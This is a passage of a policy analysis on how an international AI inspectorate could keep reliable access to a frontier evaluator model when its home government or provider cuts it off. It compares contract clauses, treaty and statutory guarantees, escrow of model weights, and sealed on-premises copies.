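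Others read the order as proof of US power. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, wrote that the United States had "reaffirmed its control of a critical chokepoint", and compared that control with China's over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most*, from an Australian think tank, concluded that governments now treat frontier models as strategic assets. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said that countries cut off from advanced models could be "in an extremely vulnerable position" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

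Reiners and Froman disagree partly because Reiners is writing about what Washington intended and Froman about what it can do. The second question is now largely settled. Farrell and Newman argued in 2019 that a state needs both jurisdiction over the central companies and a legal instrument to use against them, and that the United States then had no instrument for cutting other countries out of internet services. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law as such an instrument. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible on its face and other lawyers doubted it, but the company obeyed within hours.

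An inspectorate loses its evaluator whether a government planned the cutoff order or issued it in haste. A government that acts hastily is also harder to deter, because deterrence depends on the government weighing the consequences first.

Reiners's argument that the United States would harm itself is persuasive for a cutoff of all Europe, but much less so for a cutoff of one inspectorate, which would avoid most of the commercial damage. The US government has also shown that it will accept some harm to its own interests to obstruct an international body it opposes. It put the International Criminal Court on its sanctions list four days before Reiners's article appeared.

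Reiners also reports that the EU asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models and did not get even an informal promise. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, had made this his main request when he went to Washington to sign a declaration on AI supply chains. The refusal is weak evidence of bad intentions, because governments seldom give up an option without getting something in return. But an inspectorate would be asking for something that 27 friendly states could not get.

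On balance, the evidence does not suggest that Washington is preparing to cut off its allies' access to American models. An inspectorate has more reason to fear a cutoff if it or its provider has a serious dispute with Washington. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, which suggests that Anthropic's bad relations with the administration may have mattered as much as what its models could do. An inspectorate choosing an evaluator would be wise to ask how the provider gets on with its own government.

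### GPS and the cost of duplication

The power to deny access can push others to spend heavily on alternatives even if nobody uses it. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises a white paper in which Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski draw this lesson from satellite navigation. The possibility that the United States might deny the GPS signal was enough for Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou. They warn that unexplained restrictions on AI will lead to the same costly duplication, including by allies.

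There are signs of this already. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said the June order showed a need to "build out and diversify". Canada had announced a plan that month to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. Farrell describes the wider danger as a security dilemma, in which each country's effort to protect itself makes the others feel threatened, so they do the same.

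The fear that other countries will build their own alternatives may not restrain a home state much in the short run. European governments agreed to fund Galileo, their alternative to GPS, in 2002, and its first services began in 2016. If a new AI industry took nearly as long to build, the officials who ordered a cutoff would have left office before their country suffered the full harm, while the benefit of stopping an inspectorate's finding would be immediate. The delay could be shorter for AI because customers can already switch to Chinese open-weight models.

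Duplication would also cost more to maintain. A navigation satellite can work for a decade or longer, but providers replace their leading models about once a year. A country that wanted an independent evaluator of the same quality would have to keep paying for new models.

An inspectorate would still benefit from duplication by others. If it had tested comparable models from several home states, it could manage without any one of them, just as a phone that receives several navigation systems can manage without GPS. Farrell and Newman point out that international oil markets have no single point of control because supply is so diversified. In the condition above, more suppliers would raise f and give any government less reason to order a cutoff.

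A fallback model protects an inspectorate only if it and the main model are under different governments. The United States has reportedly considered restricting the use of Chinese open models at home, according to the University of Surrey. If it persuaded its allies to do the same, an inspectorate based in one of those countries might have to give up its Chinese fallback, and would then depend on the US government for access to both its main evaluator and the replacement.

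## Contracts and agreements between governments that guarantee access

An inspectorate can ask in advance for promises of access, from the provider in a contract and from the provider's home state in a treaty, statute or licence. A good contract could prevent most cutoffs that a provider chooses to make, such as retiring a model early. But a binding government order overrides the contract, and only a promise from the government itself can help against that.

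### What the contract should contain

Most agreements with AI providers contain broad provisions that allow suspension for regulatory compliance, according to *Who pulls the plug* (2026) by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An inspectorate would want to narrow those provisions and add eight clauses.

| Clause | Cutoffs it helps against | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | Unannounced changes and rerouting to another model | Filters that a government orders |
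| Long notice of retirement | Retirement | A provider that goes out of business |
| No suspension during an inspection | Commercial suspension and informal government requests | Binding orders |
| Transition period | Retirement and the end of the contract | Orders with immediate effect |
| Duty to contest orders in court | Orders with a weak legal basis | The time a court takes |
| Duty to report government requests | Informal requests and deliberate slowdowns | Orders that impose secrecy |
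| Damages | Breaches that the provider chooses | Money does not restore the model |
| Neutral arbitration | Disputes with the provider about any of these clauses | The home state is not a party |

The version clause has to cover the weights, the safety filters, the settings that customers control and any substitute model. It should entitle the inspectorate to the same version that comparable customers in the home state receive. Chicago Policy Review warns that the United States may move towards "export-grade intelligence", in which different countries receive different versions of the same American system.

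The notice period should be long enough for revalidation and for any dispute over findings made with the old model. If revalidation takes two months and an appeal can last ten, the inspectorate needs a year's notice, six times what Anthropic promises its ordinary customers. The inspectorate should expect to pay for this, because the provider would have to keep computers running for an old model with perhaps one remaining user.

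If suspension is banned only during inspections, the inspectorate has to tell the provider that an inspection is under way in order to rely on the ban. This is a problem because the provider may compete with the company under inspection. It would be simpler to forbid suspension at all times except on a few stated grounds, since a busy inspectorate would nearly always have an inspection open anyway.

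Good records would make all of these clauses easier to enforce. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to record when they lost access and which substitute they used, and to check whether a provider could still route requests to a suspended model. An inspectorate could require the provider to name, with each answer, the model that produced it.

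### Terms that banks and UN agencies already use

European law requires some suppliers to help their customers leave. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has regulated contracts between financial firms, such as banks and insurers, and their technology suppliers since January 2025. If a supplier supports a critical function, the contract must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves to another supplier or brings the work in-house. The supplier must also report developments that could seriously affect its ability to deliver. DORA doesn't cover an inspectorate or say how long the transition must last, but its wording would be a good starting point for an inspectorate's own contract.

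The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, covers cloud customers more generally. As adopted, it lets a customer switch provider on no more than two months' notice, followed by a transition of up to 30 days. If that is technically unfeasible, the provider can extend the transition to up to seven months. The provider must keep the service running in the meantime and let the customer take its data. Under these rules, an inspectorate could take its transcripts but not the model, which is the provider's property. The rules are also written for customers who want to leave, and an inspectorate usually wants to keep its access.

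The United Nations' general conditions of contract come closer to what an inspectorate needs. They forbid a contractor to take instructions from any outside authority about its work for the UN, and require it to notify the UN promptly if such an authority tries to impose instructions or restrictions. Had AISI held a contract with this clause in September 2026, an American provider that received the White House's request would have had to tell AISI, which instead learned of the request from Politico. The conditions for buying goods add that if a government refuses or delays an export licence, the contractor must consult the UN so that the UN can take up the matter itself.

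UN contracts refer unresolved disputes to arbitration under the rules of UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, rather than to a national court. This suits an inspectorate, which would not want a court in the provider's home state to decide whether the provider broke its promise. More than 170 states have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards under the New York Convention of 1958. But the convention lets a court refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its own country's public policy, and an American court could well refuse to enforce one that required a company to violate an export-control order.

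### Microsoft's promise to go to court

In April 2025, when European customers were worried about depending on American technology, Microsoft made the best-known promise to contest government orders. It said that if any government ordered it to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest" the order, in court if necessary. It promised to write this into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It also said it would store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland, a form of escrow, and give European partners the right to use them if a court made it suspend services.

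A year later, the company had put the commitment into those contracts, according to *One year on*, by Microsoft executives Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026). It had also made a continuity arrangement with Delos Cloud, a German company that runs a cloud for the public sector.

An inspectorate that copied this wording would find several gaps in it:

- The commitment covers national governments and the Commission, so an international body would have to negotiate its own.
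- It concerns orders to stop cloud operations in Europe. A sanctions listing that forced Microsoft to drop one customer might not count.
- Microsoft promised to contest an order, but not to keep the service running until a court had ruled.
- It offers customers compensation if it discloses their data in breach of EU law, but its announcement mentions none for a suspension.

The ICC's experience suggests that the gap for single customers matters. Microsoft told the UK Parliament that the court itself had decided to disconnect its sanctioned prosecutor, Karim Khan, from his email. According to *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026), Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reporting indicated that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose all service. If the reporting is right, the pressure to disconnect Khan came through Microsoft.

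Going to court may not help much either. *A 'Kill Switch' Could Shutter Europe's Access to US Tech* (Rudolph, 2025) cites the Congressional Research Service's finding that most challenges to the use of the 1977 emergency powers law have failed. Rudolph, who once ran a cybersecurity unit at the White House budget office, also points out that a president could threaten a provider's federal contracts without using that law at all. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm, adds that the promise holds only as long as the US government obeys its courts.

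A duty to contest such orders is still worth having. An American customer sued 11 days after the June order, while Anthropic negotiated. A clause could require the provider to ask a court for an emergency stay within two days, to tell the inspectorate what the order says as far as the law allows, and to do no more than the order requires. The last requirement might have mattered most in June, if Anthropic could have separated foreign users from American ones.

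### Why a contract gives way to an order

A provider that receives a binding order can usually stop serving the inspectorate without breaching the contract. Many contracts include a compliance-with-law clause, which puts the provider's duty to obey the law first. The UN's contract conditions have a similar clause, which an American provider would read as covering American export law.

Contracts also commonly include a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from performing when events beyond its control prevent it from doing so. Many such clauses list government acts alongside wars and floods. The UN's definition is narrower, covering acts of nature, war, revolution, terrorism and events of "a similar nature or force". An inspectorate could argue that an export-control letter is none of these.

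Winning that argument might not help, because the law can excuse the provider even if the contract doesn't address the issue. In a 1920 case, *Ralli Brothers*, an English court refused to enforce a promise to pay shipping charges in Spain above the maximum that Spanish law allowed. Courts have since treated the case as authority for refusing to enforce a duty that is illegal where it must be performed. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly all US states have adopted for sales of goods, excuses a seller who complies in good faith with a government order "whether or not it later proves to be invalid". An API is a service rather than goods, but American courts apply a similar principle to other contracts. Under that principle, Anthropic would not have been liable for obeying the June order just because the order's legal basis was doubtful.

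**If the contract allows suspension only under a binding order, a provider that cuts off the inspectorate at a government's private request is in breach.** The company can explain this to the officials, who must then either drop the request or issue a formal order. AISI had no comparable protection in September.

The size of the damages affects whether a provider would keep this commitment. Providers' standard terms often cap liability at about a year's fees. In the earlier example, a provider gave up $2 million a year from the inspectorate to avoid an expected sanctions loss of $10 million. If the contract also made it pay a fixed sum for stopping without a binding order, continuing would be cheaper once that sum exceeded $8 million. Few providers would accept a penalty of four times the annual fee, and some courts would not enforce one that looked like a punishment rather than an estimate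 of the loss.

The parties could also agree that the provider must pay the inspectorate even when an order forces it to stop providing access. The money would help the inspectorate test a replacement, but the inspectorate could not repeat an old test on a model it no longer had. Sanctions might also block the payment.

### What a promise by the home state is worth

Chavez argues that no American provider can guarantee its services will remain available, and that only the US government can, by binding itself. A government can promise this in several legal forms, some much easier to withdraw than others. The table uses the United States as the example.

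| Form of promise | Whom it binds | How a later government could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Nobody in law | By changing its policy |
| Standing export licence | The Commerce Department, while the licence lasts | By revoking the licence, possibly without notice |
| Sanctions exemption in a Treasury licence | The Treasury, while the licence lasts | By revoking the licence |
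| Treaty article without a statute | The country towards other states, but often not agencies in domestic courts | By leaving the treaty, or through a later statute |
| Exemption in a statute | All agencies and the president | Only through Congress |
| Headquarters agreement | The host country | By ending or renegotiating the agreement |

In the United States, a treaty article guaranteeing uninterrupted access might not stop an official from signing an order that cuts it off. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty can bind the country under international law without being enforceable in its courts. Congress has to pass a statute to give such a treaty domestic effect. If a later statute conflicts with a treaty, American courts apply the statute, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. An inspectorate would therefore want both the treaty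 article and a statute that exempts its evaluator from export-control and sanctions powers.

A country's own statute can also limit the access that a treaty guarantees. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if the inspection might threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception. Legislators would probably want a similar one for a powerful AI model.

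Other states could respond to a broken treaty promise even if no American court would. A treaty could also reduce what the home state gains by breaking it. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, for example, could pause its 30-day approval period whenever the inspectorate lost its evaluator, so that a home state could not use a cutoff to win approval for its own company's training run. One advantage over damages is that the pause would take effect without a ruling on who was to blame. But a rival might be tempted to cause a cutoff to delay the run, so the treaty would need to limit how long the pause could last.

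A Chinese promise would depend even more on how other states reacted to a breach, because an inspectorate could hardly expect a Chinese court to overrule a ministry on national security.

Domestic courts can enforce headquarters agreements. In 1987 Congress ordered the closure of the Palestine Liberation Organization's offices in the United States, and the Justice Department tried to close its mission to the UN in New York. A federal judge blocked the mission's closure in 1988, ruling that Congress had not clearly said it meant to override the UN's headquarters agreement. Later that year, however, the State Department refused the organisation's leader, Yasser Arafat, a visa to address the General Assembly, so the Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. The larger problem for an inspectorate is that such an agreement binds only the host government. If the inspectorate were based in Vienna, the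 immunities Austria granted it would not bind the US Commerce Department.

A standing export licence would be quicker to obtain than a treaty or statute, and it could name the inspectorate, the model and the permitted uses in advance. But existing rules allow the government to revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice", as Chavez notes. The American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of US technology abroad, offers participating groups of companies preferential export licensing, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) by GPPi, a Berlin think tank. GPPi says the programme's exact shape is still unknown. Preferential licensing would speed up an application, but the government could still revoke the licence.

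The United States has occasionally gone further and given up the technical ability to cut others off. It stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without that capability, so a later president could not degrade their signal just by signing an order. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be a copy of the weights outside the home state's control.

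### How nuclear and chemical inspectors get equipment and services

The IAEA and the OPCW also depend on technology from their member states, but in a different way. Under Article X of the IAEA's statute, members "may" make services, equipment and facilities available but are not required to. The agency buys much of its equipment from companies, and more than 20 states run voluntary support programmes that develop instruments, train inspectors and lend experts at no cost to the agency. The oldest, the American programme, began in 1977.

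No member has to supply the IAEA with a particular camera or detector. The agency has been able to tolerate this because it owns its equipment once it arrives, and a camera keeps recording even if relations with the supplier's government turn bad. An evaluator model behind an API stops working for the inspectorate as soon as its access is cut off. The state support programmes are therefore a good precedent for funding an evaluator, but a poor one for keeping it available.

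Laboratory analysis is a closer comparison, since both agencies need it continually and send much of it to laboratories in member states. The OPCW uses laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two of them to analyse any sample sent off-site. The IAEA sends samples to a network of laboratories in several countries, using codes that hide where the samples came from. A government that told its laboratory to stop work would delay a result but seldom prevent it. It would also find it hard to time the order to block a particular country's sample, because the laboratory would not know whose sample it had.

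Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state also may not stop inspectors from bringing equipment that the member states have approved in advance and that the OPCW's secretariat considers necessary. A similar article in an AI agreement could settle in advance which evaluator models inspectors may bring, so that a Chinese company could not object to an approved American model on the day of the visit. Because that article would bind only the inspected state, the agreement would also need to require the evaluator model's home state to let the model leave the country and keep working.

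### What governments have asked for so far

The June order prompted allied governments to ask Washington for guarantees within days. Leaders at the Group of Seven (G7) summit in Evian discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the restricted models, according to diplomatic sources cited in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). Delegates raised the idea mainly with Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

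Keir Starmer, then the UK's prime minister, sought an exemption for British citizens and companies. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) reports that an unnamed US official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", because the restrictions were meant to protect American technology. The summit ended on 17 June with a joint statement promising closer cooperation on AI. The G7 has no formal powers, as B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) notes in its report on the statement. Nine days after the summit, the Commerce Department exempted a group of trusted partners, all of them American organisations.

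The European Union tried next, when it joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains. It had something to offer, since the United States wanted it to sign and it was due to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips under a trade agreement, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. In the week of the signing, the EU's senior digital official, Roberto Viola, warned that limits on frontier models would feed fears that outsiders could switch the technology "on and off" (Dinzeo (2026), *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*).

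The EU signed in late June without the access guarantee that Viola had sought. According to Reiners, France had dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips. Washington was therefore willing to rule out that demand without promising to keep supplying the EU. By October, the June order had ended and AISI had reportedly regained its early access, though neither change came with a guarantee. Reiners therefore overstated the case in writing that month that controls on frontier models had only tightened since the G7 talks.

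In November the United States and several partners signed the San Francisco Declaration under Pax Silica. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026) reports that the declaration promises more effort to protect sensitive AI technology that hostile actors could use for military or intelligence advantage. Before the signing, EU countries had objected to vague definitions and risks to their regulatory autonomy (Euronews, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026). The signatories plan working groups, where a member of a future inspectorate could raise the question of access. But the declaration's main purpose is to keep technology inside the alliance, which does not include China.

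An inspectorate with both the United States and China as members would fit badly into any such arrangement. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a leaked State Department letter warned 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. Washington would presumably exempt an inspectorate it had helped to create, but the inspectorate's members might want a written exemption.

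The firmest American assurance so far went to the United Arab Emirates, which the Trump administration promised continued access to American chips as long as it keeps to agreed security terms. Officials called the promise "ironclad", though Chavez notes that it is neither a law nor a general pledge against cutoffs. It still suggests that Washington will promise supply in return for security conditions and a large customer. An inspectorate could agree to such conditions but could not buy on that scale. Even the Emirates wanted more say. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, said that partners should take part in setting controls rather than "having something that gets imposed".

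According to the University of Surrey's summary, a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommends negotiating access guarantees between governments rather than through commercial contracts. The June order supports this recommendation for cutoffs imposed by governments, since no customer's contract kept Fable 5 running. But Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that some AI companies depend on huge investment and might fail. A promise from Washington would not keep a bankrupt provider's servers on or prevent a provider from retiring a model in the ordinary way. An inspectorate therefore needs a contract even if it gets a government guarantee, and for now it is much more likely to get the contract.

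### Whether a state would bind itself over a dangerous model

A government has a serious reason to refuse a guarantee, because it cannot know what next year's model will be able to do or whether someone will find a way around its safeguards. If the evaluator could help an attacker shut down a power grid, no responsible government would promise to leave it running in all circumstances. The official who called an exemption illogical made a version of this argument, since a control on foreign access loses its purpose if foreigners can obtain exemptions.

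That argument is strong against Starmer's request to exempt whole countries, which would restore access for millions of people. It is weaker against exempting one institution with a few hundred vetted users, recorded requests and a guarded site. The Commerce Department accepted this reasoning in June when it let trusted partners' foreign employees use Mythos 5.

A narrow exemption would still let the home state act in an emergency, but would limit its reasons for doing so. Chavez proposes that the US government cut off a trusted partner only on specific grounds, such as diverting technology to banned users, prohibited military or intelligence use, a serious security breach or the theft of model weights. The government would normally have to name the law it was using and give the partner notice and a chance to fix the problem. It would try lesser steps first, such as slower service, and have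 a faster procedure for emergencies. An adverse finding against an American company would not be a valid ground.

Chavez designed these rules for allies and would limit them to partners that accept security commitments in return. An inspectorate with Chinese staff would have to meet stricter conditions to qualify. For example, the exemption could cover grading transcripts at any site but planning attacks only at guarded ones. Any slowdown in service would also need a limit, so that the inspectorate could still meet its deadlines.

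Much depends on who decides that an emergency exists. World trade law has faced this problem for decades, because its security exception lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential interests. The United States maintains that only the state taking the action can judge whether it is necessary. A World Trade Organization panel disagreed in 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia. Another panel ruled against American steel tariffs in 2022, and the United States rejected the decision. It would probably also insist on deciding for itself whether an emergency justified restricting access to an evaluator model.

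The agreement might let the home state suspend the evaluator's access for a few days on its own judgement. Access would then return unless an independent panel upheld the suspension. The panel would have to see secret evidence, which governments dislike showing to foreigners, and nobody could force the home state to obey its ruling. But if the home state kept the suspension in place after the panel ruled against it, it would be openly breaching the agreement, and would find that harder to pass off as the company's own decision.

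## Escrow, local copies of the weights and standby evaluators

Contracts and treaties protect an inspectorate only if the provider and the home state keep their promises during a dispute. The inspectorate would depend less on those promises if it held a copy of the evaluator, could obtain one after a cutoff, or had a second model ready to take over. Customers have long used escrow to obtain copies of software, but no leading AI company is publicly known to have placed a closed model's weights in escrow for a customer.

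### How ordinary software escrow works

A company that licenses a program from a supplier usually receives only the object code, the version that a computer runs. To fix or change the program, the company would need the source code, which programmers can read. In an escrow agreement, the supplier deposits the source code with a neutral agent, who gives it to the customer if an event specified in the agreement occurs.

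A guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons describes the standard terms of NCC, a large British escrow agent. The supplier has 30 days to make the deposit. The agent then tests the deposit as thoroughly as the customer will pay for. In the cheapest test, the agent confirms that the files are complete and readable, and in the most thorough one it builds the whole program from the source code. The agent releases the deposit if the supplier becomes insolvent or seriously neglects its duty to maintain the program.

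To start a release, the customer writes to the agent, who forwards the notice to the supplier. According to Escode's *What you need to know about the software escrow release process*, the supplier typically has ten business days to respond. If the supplier agrees or doesn't respond, the agent releases the deposit. If the supplier states in writing that no release event has occurred, the parties follow the agreement's dispute procedure. The agent has little reason to take the customer's side, and typically resists any liability for releasing the code, as Kilpatrick Townsend's *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements* notes.

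Customers who use software over the internet don't even have the object code, so they lose the program as soon as the service stops. Morgan Lewis' *SaaS Escrow Considerations Part 2* (2017) suggests that their escrow agreements also allow release of the escrowed material when the supplier fails to keep the service available, using the contract's uptime targets to decide when an outage is long enough. An inspectorate with API access would need a similar clause.

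### What a model deposit has to contain

Rebuilding a model from source code would mean training it again, which is expensive. The provider therefore has to deposit the trained weights, along with everything else that affects the model's answers.

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The model cannot run |
| Tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units the model reads | The model receives the wrong units and produces nonsense |
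| Serving software, in the exact version the provider uses | The model may not start, or may answer differently |
| Settings, including any standing instructions the provider adds to requests | The copy behaves differently from the API version |
| Safety filters | The copy answers requests that the API version refused, so the results are not comparable |
| Test records | Nobody can show that the copy is the model the inspectorate has been using |

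The software that runs a model is easy to overlook. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the ready-made package for running it relied on several pre-release components, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) from vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. An inspectorate that kept only the weights might be unable to find those components two years later.

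The provider may also need other companies' permission to deposit their software. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* makes the supplier responsible for getting that permission. If the provider normally runs the model on chips that it doesn't sell, it would have to deposit a version that runs on chips the inspectorate can buy.

A few escrow agents already advertise a service for AI. In *What is AI escrow?*, Codekeeper offers to hold weights, training data, instructions and settings. It suggests releasing them if the provider discontinues a model version, or if performance stays below an agreed level. At the highest of its three levels of checking, engineers try to rebuild and run the system in isolation. Escode's *What is software escrow?* also lists a service for model weights. ITWeb's *Is escrow necessary or relevant to AI?* describes a similar one that includes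 instructions for keeping the system running.

These are sales pages aimed mostly at businesses that have built products on somebody else's model. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* says that after a release, customers can redeploy their work "on the same model or a different one". A different model would be good enough for a shop's chatbot, but an inspectorate would need to revalidate it.

### A design for the ISIA

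Suppose the ISIA, the inspectorate in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty, is based in Vienna and uses a closed American model through an API. The provider agrees to deposit the model before the ISIA uses it in any inspection. A Swiss escrow agent with no American parent company keeps one encrypted copy in Geneva. The ISIA keeps another on its own machines in Vienna but cannot decrypt it.

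The agent first calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, so that anyone can later check that the file has not changed. The fingerprint doesn't prove that the provider deposited the right model, so the agent also decrypts the copy under the provider's supervision and runs it on 400 archived cases, while the ISIA sends the same cases to the API. The agent repeats part of the test with the machines disconnected from the internet, to check whether any component needs to contact the provider.

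The two sets of answers will rarely match word for word, because small rounding differences between chips can change a model's choice of words. The agent should compare the verdicts instead. Suppose the API version changes its verdict on 2% of cases when it judges them twice. A correct copy should then disagree with it on about 8 of the 400 cases, and the number would seldom exceed 14 by chance. If they disagreed on 20, the agent should suspect a missing filter or a wrong setting.

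Release conditions should cover every kind of cutoff, and somebody other than the provider must be able to confirm that each has been met.

| Cutoff | Condition for release | Who or what confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement | The retirement date arrives | The provider's public notice |
| Altered model | Verdicts on control cases change by more than an agreed amount | The agent, by repeating the test |
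| Suspension, slowdown or informal government request | The API is down for 24 hours, or below an agreed speed for seven days | The agent's own monitoring |
| Export-control order or sanctions listing | The API is down for 24 hours, or the government publishes the order | The agent's monitoring, or the order |
| Insolvency | The provider enters bankruptcy or stops trading | Court records |

**The ISIA should not have to prove why it lost access.** AISI went without new models in September 2026, and for weeks afterwards it could not have proved why.

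The ordinary procedure would be too slow for an inspection with a deadline. In the design below, the provider can still object, but only after the release. If its objection succeeds, the ISIA has to stop using the copy. The times for obtaining and setting up machines are rough estimates.

| Step | Ordinary escrow | ISIA design |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and response | 14 days if the provider does not object | 1 day |
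| Obtaining suitable machines | Weeks or months | None, because they are already installed |
| Delivering the files | About 3.5 hours for 1.56 terabytes at 1 gigabit per second | None, because a copy is already there |
| Decrypting and loading the model | 1 day | 1 day |
| Repeating the test on known cases | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | More than two weeks, plus the wait for machines | About 3 days |

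A delay of over two weeks would use up about half of the 30 days that the draft treaty allows for reviewing a training run. Practice matters as well as preparation. Escode's *Release conditions management* recommends testing because the customer still has to read, rebuild and redeploy the application after a release from escrow.

### How much hardware a copy needs

Providers generally do not publish the size of their closed models, so the best available guide is a large open-weight model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them to process each token. All 2.8 trillion still have to be in memory, because different tokens use different weights.

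Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored in 4 bits (half a byte) each, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes. The published files are larger, at 1.56 terabytes. Eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each would provide 1.54 terabytes, which is not quite enough for the weights, and the model also needs memory for the conversations it is processing. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company, puts the minimum memory at about 2 terabytes.

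vLLM ran Kimi K3 on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and measured 118 tokens per second for each user. The speed rose to 370 when a small model drafted the text and Kimi K3 checked it. If the evaluator writes 5,000 tokens about each of the 400 test cases, it produces 2 million tokens. At 118 tokens per second, working through the cases one at a time would take 4.7 hours.

Sixteen such chips would therefore be enough for the trial run and a modest number of inspections, but a full workload would need more. Spheron, another cloud company, quotes Moonshot's advice to use at least 64 chips, though it does not treat that figure as a sizing plan. A closed evaluator could be larger or smaller than Kimi K3, so the ISIA should ask the provider how much memory the evaluator needs before buying any hardware.

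### What the home state can do to a deposit

If the escrow agent keeps the deposit in the United States, the US government can order the agent not to release the model. A sanctions listing would have the same effect. A US deposit would still help if the provider went bankrupt, because American bankruptcy law lets a customer keep its licence to use intellectual property, along with its rights under a related escrow agreement.

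Sending the deposit abroad is an export. The Commerce Department no longer has a specific rule on model weights, but it could still require a licence by letter. Making the deposit while relations are good would be safer, because the government can refuse a licence far more easily than it can recover weights that are already abroad.

A deposit that is already abroad can still fall under US law. The June 2026 order to Anthropic covered more than exports. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the letter that eased the order as lifting the licence requirement to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" Mythos 5 to approved organisations. Under similar wording, the agent would need a licence to send the copy from Geneva to Vienna (a re-export) or to hand it over to an ISIA office in Geneva (an in-country transfer). The letter also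 mentioned "deemed" exports and re-exports, which happen when a foreign national gains access to an item. The ISIA should therefore ask at the start for a single licence covering the deposit, its release, later moves between offices and use by staff of every nationality.

Encryption offers a partial way round this. Under US export rules, storing strongly encrypted technology abroad generally does not count as an export, provided that only the sender and the intended recipient can decrypt it and that it is not stored in certain countries, such as China. If weights count as technology, a provider could place an encrypted copy in Geneva without a licence. But giving someone the key would need the same permission as giving them the weights, so the home state could refuse and leave the ISIA unable to decrypt the copy.

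The Swiss agent would also worry that it could be listed itself for helping a listed inspectorate. A government might be a better custodian than a company, because the US government would probably be more reluctant to punish Switzerland than a small Swiss firm.

### Running a sealed copy on the inspectorate's premises

The ISIA could avoid waiting for a release by running a sealed copy from the start. A sealed copy runs on the customer's premises, but encryption and special hardware prevent the customer from reading or copying the weights. According to the University of Surrey, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a related approach for Britain, which is to run frontier AI locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch".

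Google already sells something close to this. It made Gemini available on customers' premises in August 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Early users included several Singaporean government agencies, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. Google offers a connected version and an air-gapped one, which has no link to outside networks, and the two would behave very differently in a cutoff.

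Google Cloud's *How it works* describes the connected version. The customer buys a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, and a Google technician installs the software. The server must then keep sending Google proof over the internet that nobody has altered it. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the model shuts down until the connection returns. The proof also relies on a service run by Intel, so a second American company could interrupt the process. An ISIA with this version would keep its transcripts on its own premises, but its access would be hardly more secure than with an API.

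The air-gapped version has no such link. Cirrascale, an American cloud company, began offering it on a single server in April 2026. According to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), the model is stored only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the server, it shuts down and has to go back to the supplier. To get a new version of Gemini, the customer must briefly connect the server to Google or swap it for another one.

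A government order would not stop an air-gapped server that was already running, but a power cut might end the ISIA's access, because it would probably need the supplier's help to reload the model. The ISIA would want backup power, a second server and an encrypted copy on disk that it could reload without the supplier. The encrypted copy would need the supplier's agreement and would again raise the question of who holds the key.

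It is less certain that the ISIA could get the provider's best model in this form. Cirrascale's chief executive told VentureBeat that the server runs the full Gemini model, but *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026), Google's announcement, mentions the Flash models, a smaller and cheaper line. The eight H200 chips in the connected version together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, too little for a model as large as Kimi K3.

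### Splitting the key among several states

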